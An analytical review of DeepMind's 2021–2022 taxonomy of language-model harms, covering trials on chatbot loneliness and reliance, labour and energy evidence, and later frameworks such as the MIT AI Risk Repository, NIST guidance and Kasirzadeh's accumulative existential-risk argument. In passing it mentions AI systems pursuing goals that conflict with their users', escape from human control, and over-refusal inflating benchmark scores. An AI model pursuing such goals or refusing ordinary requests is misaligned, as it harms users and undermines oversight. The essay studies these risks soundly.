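The original worry was that people would rely unsafely on systems that seem human. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues also compared conversational agents with video recommendation systems, which can encourage excessive use, and suggested that agents might lower users' well-being in a similar way. Later research has concentrated on attachment and loneliness, so it tests only part of these concerns.

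The best-known trial came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

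People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels of both. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Fortune (2025) reported this as a sign that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier", and mentioned a companion analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions.

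The trial can't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer. OpenAI describes the trial as a test of platform features and types of use. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang also warned against assuming that heavier use necessarily causes harm.

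Even the randomised comparisons need careful interpretation. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, after an adjustment for time spent with the chatbot. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can undo part of the benefit of randomising. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly, and Fang and colleagues acknowledged that holidays or the season might explain these changes.

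A larger British experiment gives better evidence on the effects of design. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the replies of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, encouraged a relationship with the user. They made five versions with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

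On scales of 0 to 100, the warmer versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points compared with the colder ones. They also raised reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, by 2.7 points. Talking about emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, and they never found the warmer versions clearly more helpful.

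Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people coming to want something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction. Their results fit that reading, but a rise of a few points in sadness over a month is far from addiction. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of use.

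Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared chatting with Replika, a companion app, to playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants, lasted 21 days and found that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. It also reports that, four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

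The main evidence of harm to well-being comes from following people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. This fits the idea that chatbots displace friends, though people whose friendships were already weakening may also have been more likely to keep using an AI companion.

There is now good evidence that people come to rely on language models. Kirk and colleagues showed by experiment that the way a model interacts with people can increase this reliance, and a third of the British adults in their four-week trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Whether reliance makes typical users worse off is still disputed. Trials of three or four weeks may miss slow effects, and averages can hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

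### Jobs and inequality

Weidinger and colleagues had worried less about mass unemployment than about inequality and job quality. They also expected the effects to vary by occupation. In 2021 they cited US government projections that customer service jobs would decline by 2029 while demand for translators grew, despite better translation software.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) provides some of the best-known evidence of an effect. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Because the decline is relative to other workers, it doesn't mean that 13% of them lost their jobs. If two groups start at the same size and one grows by 10%, the other ends up 13% behind if it shrinks by only about 4%. Companies can also create a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

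The cause is harder to establish. If youth hiring has also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the fall.

Danish evidence points to a smaller effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 11 occupations exposed to AI and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of them.

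Both studies could be right, since beginners can do worse in one country while average pay and hours hold steady in another. They also fit the expectation that mass unemployment would not come soon. But they test only part of the forecast that Weidinger and colleagues cared about most. To test the rest, researchers would need to track the quality of new jobs, the pace of work and workers' autonomy. Weidinger and colleagues also did not single out young people, the group in which the American decline appeared.

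### Energy for running models

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues classed environmental harm as a risk already observed, but they also forecast that running models would take more energy than training them. They gave estimates of 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Gopher and 552 tonnes for training GPT-3, but had no comparable figures for running either model. Gopher's training emissions were about the same as those from 300 passengers flying from London to New York and back.

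For a single popular model, the forecast is easy to believe. Running it overtakes training once

number of prompts × energy per prompt > energy used in training

Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours. In August 2025, Google estimated that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, about 5.4 billion prompts would use as much energy as training GPT-3. OpenAI was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025, so ChatGPT would pass that total in just over two days. This comparison mixes figures from different models, and newer ones take far more energy to train, but even if the threshold were many times higher, a popular chatbot would reach it within months.

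For a whole company the answer is less clear, because developers also run many experiments and train models that they never release. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. If electricity use followed spending, the forecast was wrong for OpenAI that year. Both use and research have grown a great deal since, and companies rarely publish how much of their electricity goes to each.

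Weidinger and colleagues also thought the indirect effects might matter more. An application can change how much people travel or buy, and they expected the resulting emissions to be larger than those from the computers themselves, and harder to measure.

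## How later risk frameworks used, extended and criticised the taxonomy

The best evidence of the taxonomy's influence is a later framework that adopted its structure. A citation is weaker evidence, since researchers cite papers for many reasons. Similar categories alone show very little, because anyone listing the harms of AI is likely to include bias, privacy and misinformation, whether or not they have read Weidinger and colleagues.

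### Early reception

When DeepMind published the risk report in December 2021, journalists paid more attention to the models it announced the same day. The Verge's headline was about the size of Gopher, and MIT Technology Review's was about RETRO. Researchers noticed the report fairly quickly, and by March 2022 OpenAI had cited it in the paper that introduced InstructGPT.

By 21 November 2025, the 2021 report had 1,106 citations on Google Scholar and the 2022 paper had 668, according to a later update of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). Adding the two would count many works twice. For comparison, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", a well-known survey from 2023, had 225. The 2021 report is older, but it also averaged more citations a year, about 277 against 113 for the survey.

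### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, made the most thorough use of the taxonomy. They wanted a common scheme for a field where every group had its own list of risks. *The AI risk repository* (2026), the updated version of their work, explains that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. The team searched for existing classifications of AI risk, recorded each risk with a quotation and page number, and sorted the risks into a common scheme. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents, and the version of March 2026 has 1,725 from 74.

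They built the scheme using "best-fit framework synthesis", in which researchers pick an existing classification that seems to suit their material and try to sort everything into it. When some items don't fit, they change the categories and try again until everything fits.

The 2022 paper was the starting point for the repository's "domain taxonomy", which groups risks by the kind of harm. Slattery and colleagues chose it because it and its related papers were among the most cited in their review, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and it had been revised over several publications. A second scheme sorts risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release. For that scheme, they started from a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

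One member of the team began by sorting 100 risks into the six areas. Many fit none of them, especially technical failures, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers. The team added a seventh domain and several new entries, then sorted another 100 risks. After that round, they added the welfare and rights of AI systems and reworded entries that only made sense for systems that produce text. After sorting the remaining 577, they separated an AI system's dangerous capabilities from its pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones. A later update added risks from many AI systems interacting.

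| Risk area in the 2022 paper | Domain in the repository | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity | Exclusionary norms lose their own entry |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | Adds security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Adds pollution of the information ecosystem |
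| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | Adds weapons and mass harm to the entry on cyber attacks; merges surveillance with disinformation |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | Adds loss of human agency; merges overreliance with the exploitation of trust |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Adds competition between developers and failures of governance |
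| None | AI system safety, failures and limitations | New: conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness, lack of transparency, AI welfare, and multi-agent risks |

The six areas survived nearly intact, with new names and some additions. The labels "observed" and "anticipated" did not survive.

Slattery and colleagues code the 2022 paper as covering 13 of the repository's 24 subdomains. The typical document covers eight, and the broadest covers 20. Of the 11 subdomains the 2022 paper misses, six are in the new seventh domain and five are spread across the others.

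In the first version of the repository, about 60% of the risks that the team could classify fell into the 13 subdomains that the 2022 paper covers. Another 24% were about AI system safety, and most of the rest belonged to the five scattered additions. So a developer who used the 2022 paper as a checklist in 2024 would have missed roughly two in five of the risks that researchers were listing. However, the database counts a risk again each time another document lists it, so these shares reflect how often people write about a risk, which may be quite different from how much harm it does.

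The coding is also less precise than its exact numbers make it look. A single person classified each risk, and nobody outside the team has checked whether others would classify them the same way. Each risk went into only one subdomain, even when it fitted several. According to the repository, the 2022 paper doesn't cover pollution of the information ecosystem, but Weidinger and colleagues warned in it that misinformation could undermine society's shared knowledge, though they didn't give this its own heading.

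Choosing a framework partly because it is highly cited is also somewhat circular. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, recommends its repository as a common frame of reference for policymakers, auditors and companies. People who follow this recommendation will be using categories that DeepMind researchers drew up for language models, probably without knowing it. The long process of revision reduces this worry, because the team would have had to change the six areas much more if they had been a poor fit for the risks others identified.

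### From a list of risks to tests

A developer can't test a model for "toxic language" without first deciding what counts as toxic and in which setting. In "Characteristics of Harmful Text" (2022), Maribeth Rauh and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the taxonomy, set out six questions for designing such a test. The questions include who is harmed (for example, the reader or the people the text describes) and whether the harm is visible in a single output.

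That last question affects how a test has to work. One story about a male surgeon is harmless, but if 97 of a model's 100 stories about surgeons are about men, the model is stereotyping. A filter that scores each output separately can't detect this.

Yuxia Wang and colleagues adopted the taxonomy's structure more directly in *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of 939 questions that a responsible model should decline to answer. They kept five of the 2021 report's six areas and divided them into 12 types of harm and 61 more specific ones. They dropped the area on automation, access and the environment, for which the 2021 report had no sample exchanges either.

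*Do-Not-Answer* is useful for finding models that comply with plainly harmful requests. It is an incomplete measure of safety because a model that refused every question would score very well. It also can't test for harms that arise when a model answers an ordinary question badly, which include most of the taxonomy's misinformation risks.

Most tests of generative AI systems measured only what a model could produce. In "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (2023), Weidinger and a partly different group of colleagues proposed two further layers of testing, one for what happens when people use the system and another for its effects on society, the economy and the environment. Kasirzadeh was not a co-author.

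For misinformation, a test of the model alone can measure how often it is wrong. Researchers need to study users to learn how often people believe the errors and act on them, and to look beyond individual users to find out whether public trust in reliable sources is falling. These two outer layers, users and society, are much harder to test. A trial with human participants takes weeks, and by the time anyone can measure an effect on a whole society, the model has been in use for a long time.

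### Citations in official frameworks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency. It cites DeepMind's 2021 report when discussing confidently stated falsehoods, the 2022 paper when discussing privacy and intellectual property, and the 2023 paper when discussing disinformation.

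NIST did not adopt the taxonomy's structure. It has its own list of 12 risks, several of which match none of the taxonomy's six area headings, such as sexual imagery of real people and untraceable components from outside suppliers. Its suggested way of grouping the 12 draws on an international scientific report on AI safety. NIST includes only risks for which there is already evidence and leaves out speculative ones from more advanced future systems, whereas the DeepMind taxonomy also lists anticipated risks.

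Overlap in topics is a misleading measure of the taxonomy's influence here. By Slattery and colleagues' coding, the NIST guidance and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by about 30 governments, each share nine subdomains with the DeepMind taxonomy. Only NIST's citation of the taxonomy shows that NIST drew on it.

### What the taxonomy left out

The taxonomy covers only models in operation, so it leaves out data workers and hardware supply chains. By the repository's coding, neither the 2021 report nor the 2022 paper presents any risk as occurring before a model's release, while 46 of the 74 documents do. The taxonomy does attribute many harms to the choice of training data, but those harms reach people only once the model is in use.

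Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute made these harms central to "Mapping the individual, social and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models" (2024). Their 14 categories include the unjust extraction of labour and natural resources. *LLM Harms* (2025) also begins with harms that occur before development. Weidinger had already partly filled this gap in her 2023 paper, which covers some risks that arise before release.

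The taxonomy's exclusion of superintelligence has also drawn attention. Weidinger and colleagues covered only the risks of the next few years, which in 2021 was a sensible way to keep the list useful to developers. But this left out AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with their users' goals, a risk that about half of the documents in the repository now discuss. AI system safety has become the repository's largest domain, with 26% of the classified risks.

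These two criticisms are in tension. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that governments already focus too much on catastrophic risk and too little on present harms, as at the UK's AI Safety Summit. The DeepMind taxonomy was closer to their priorities than to the summit's. Someone who thinks AI could soon escape human control will find the taxonomy badly incomplete. A longer list can include both kinds of risk without settling which deserves more money and attention.

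To settle that, people would need some idea of how likely and how bad each risk is. NIST uses a standard definition, which we can write as

risk = probability of the event × size of its consequences

Suppose one harm has a 50% chance of occurring and would cause 10 units of damage, while another has a 0.1% chance and would cause 100,000. The expected damage is 5 units for the first and 100 for the second, but a plain list gives each harm one line. The taxonomy's two labels reflect the strength of the evidence but not the size of the harm, and an unobserved risk can easily be worse than an observed one.

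The later frameworks have not really fixed this. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository doesn't capture likelihood, severity or the ways risks interact, and call for work on the first two. NIST advises organisations to direct their resources by severity and likelihood but leaves them to estimate both. The gap is understandable, at least in a taxonomy of general-purpose models, because the damage from an error depends on how people use the model. Ranking risks for particular uses would be more realistic, and the thresholds Weidinger and colleagues proposed would depend on such rankings.

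Because the taxonomy leaves out benefits, it also can't show whether people are better off with a model than without one. A model that works worse in Javanese than in English treats Javanese speakers unequally, but they may still be better off than with no model at all. NIST notes in a footnote that any claim of harm assumes a baseline for comparison, so it chooses examples in which people end up worse off than they would have been without any AI system. Its guidance also mentions experts who distrust AI too much and so miss out on its benefits. Several of the DeepMind authors went further in "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024), which considers opportunities alongside risks. Weidinger and colleagues' decision to leave out benefits was defensible because their purpose was to map the risks, but deciding whether to release a model requires considering both.

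Perhaps the most awkward problem is that DeepMind was building language models while its staff decided which of the models' risks to list. There is no sign that they suppressed anything, and a company hoping to look harmless would hardly have published 21 ways its products could hurt people. But an employer's influence can be subtler. The taxonomy has no entry for competition between AI companies or for governments' failure to regulate them, and Slattery and colleagues had to add both. This is partly because the taxonomy focuses on language models, but a developer's own researchers may also be slow to notice such risks or reluctant to write about them.

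Later projects have brought in more outsiders. NIST consulted a public working group and took comments on its guidance. The advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and the independent experts who wrote it had full control of the content. This approach removes the employer's influence but brings the usual difficulties of a large committee.

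### Kasirzadeh's later research

Kasirzadeh has continued to work on the harms of language models, first with Gabriel, who also co-wrote the taxonomy. Their paper "In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence" (2022) examines what it would mean for a conversational agent to follow human values. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that people in conversation expect each other to say enough but not too much, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear.

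Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the right norms also depend on the purpose of the conversation, and they discuss scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative exchange. Inventing facts is a serious fault in an answer about medicine, but a short story may need many invented facts. In a political debate, an agent may have to treat citizens' differing views with respect, while in science it should give far more weight to the evidence. Developers therefore can't align an agent by applying one list of values in the same way everywhere. The main practical difficulty is that a single conversation can change purpose without warning, as when a novelist asks whether a poison in the plot would really work.

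Kasirzadeh's best-known later argument concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she describes the conventional view that such a catastrophe would be sudden and decisive, usually caused by a superintelligent AI. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the term for a single decisive moment and excludes a series of events that are disastrous only when taken together.

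Kasirzadeh thinks this overlooks another route. Smaller harms from AI, usually called ethical or social risks, could build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, manipulation could weaken trust in elections while automation disrupts the economy and cyber attacks damage infrastructure. A society weakened in these ways might collapse after a shock it would once have survived.

Several harms can together cause a collapse that none of them would cause alone. Suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage a year, and that manipulation, job losses and cyber attacks each cause 4. It can repair the damage from any one or two of them. All three together cause 12, so 2 units remain unrepaired each year, and after 25 years the total is 50. If the society can't function with that much damage, it collapses, even though someone who assessed the three risks separately would have judged each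 of them tolerable.

The argument makes slow collapse a coherent possibility, but it doesn't show that collapse is likely. In the example, no harm accumulates if the society's capacity for repair can rise from 10 to 12. Societies adapt, with new laws, better security and new kinds of work, and they have recovered from wars and depressions. Kasirzadeh's case is stronger if AI also reduces the capacity for repair, for instance by making it harder for voters to agree on what has gone wrong. It is weaker if the harms stay separate, or if they are slow enough for institutions to keep up.

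The 2021 report excludes superintelligence, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to existential catastrophe doesn't require a superintelligent system, so a list of ordinary social harms could include the early stages of such a catastrophe. She uses "ethical risk" and "social risk" interchangeably for these harms. Both terms resemble the report's title, but they are also common in AI ethics, so the resemblance doesn't show that she developed the argument from the taxonomy.
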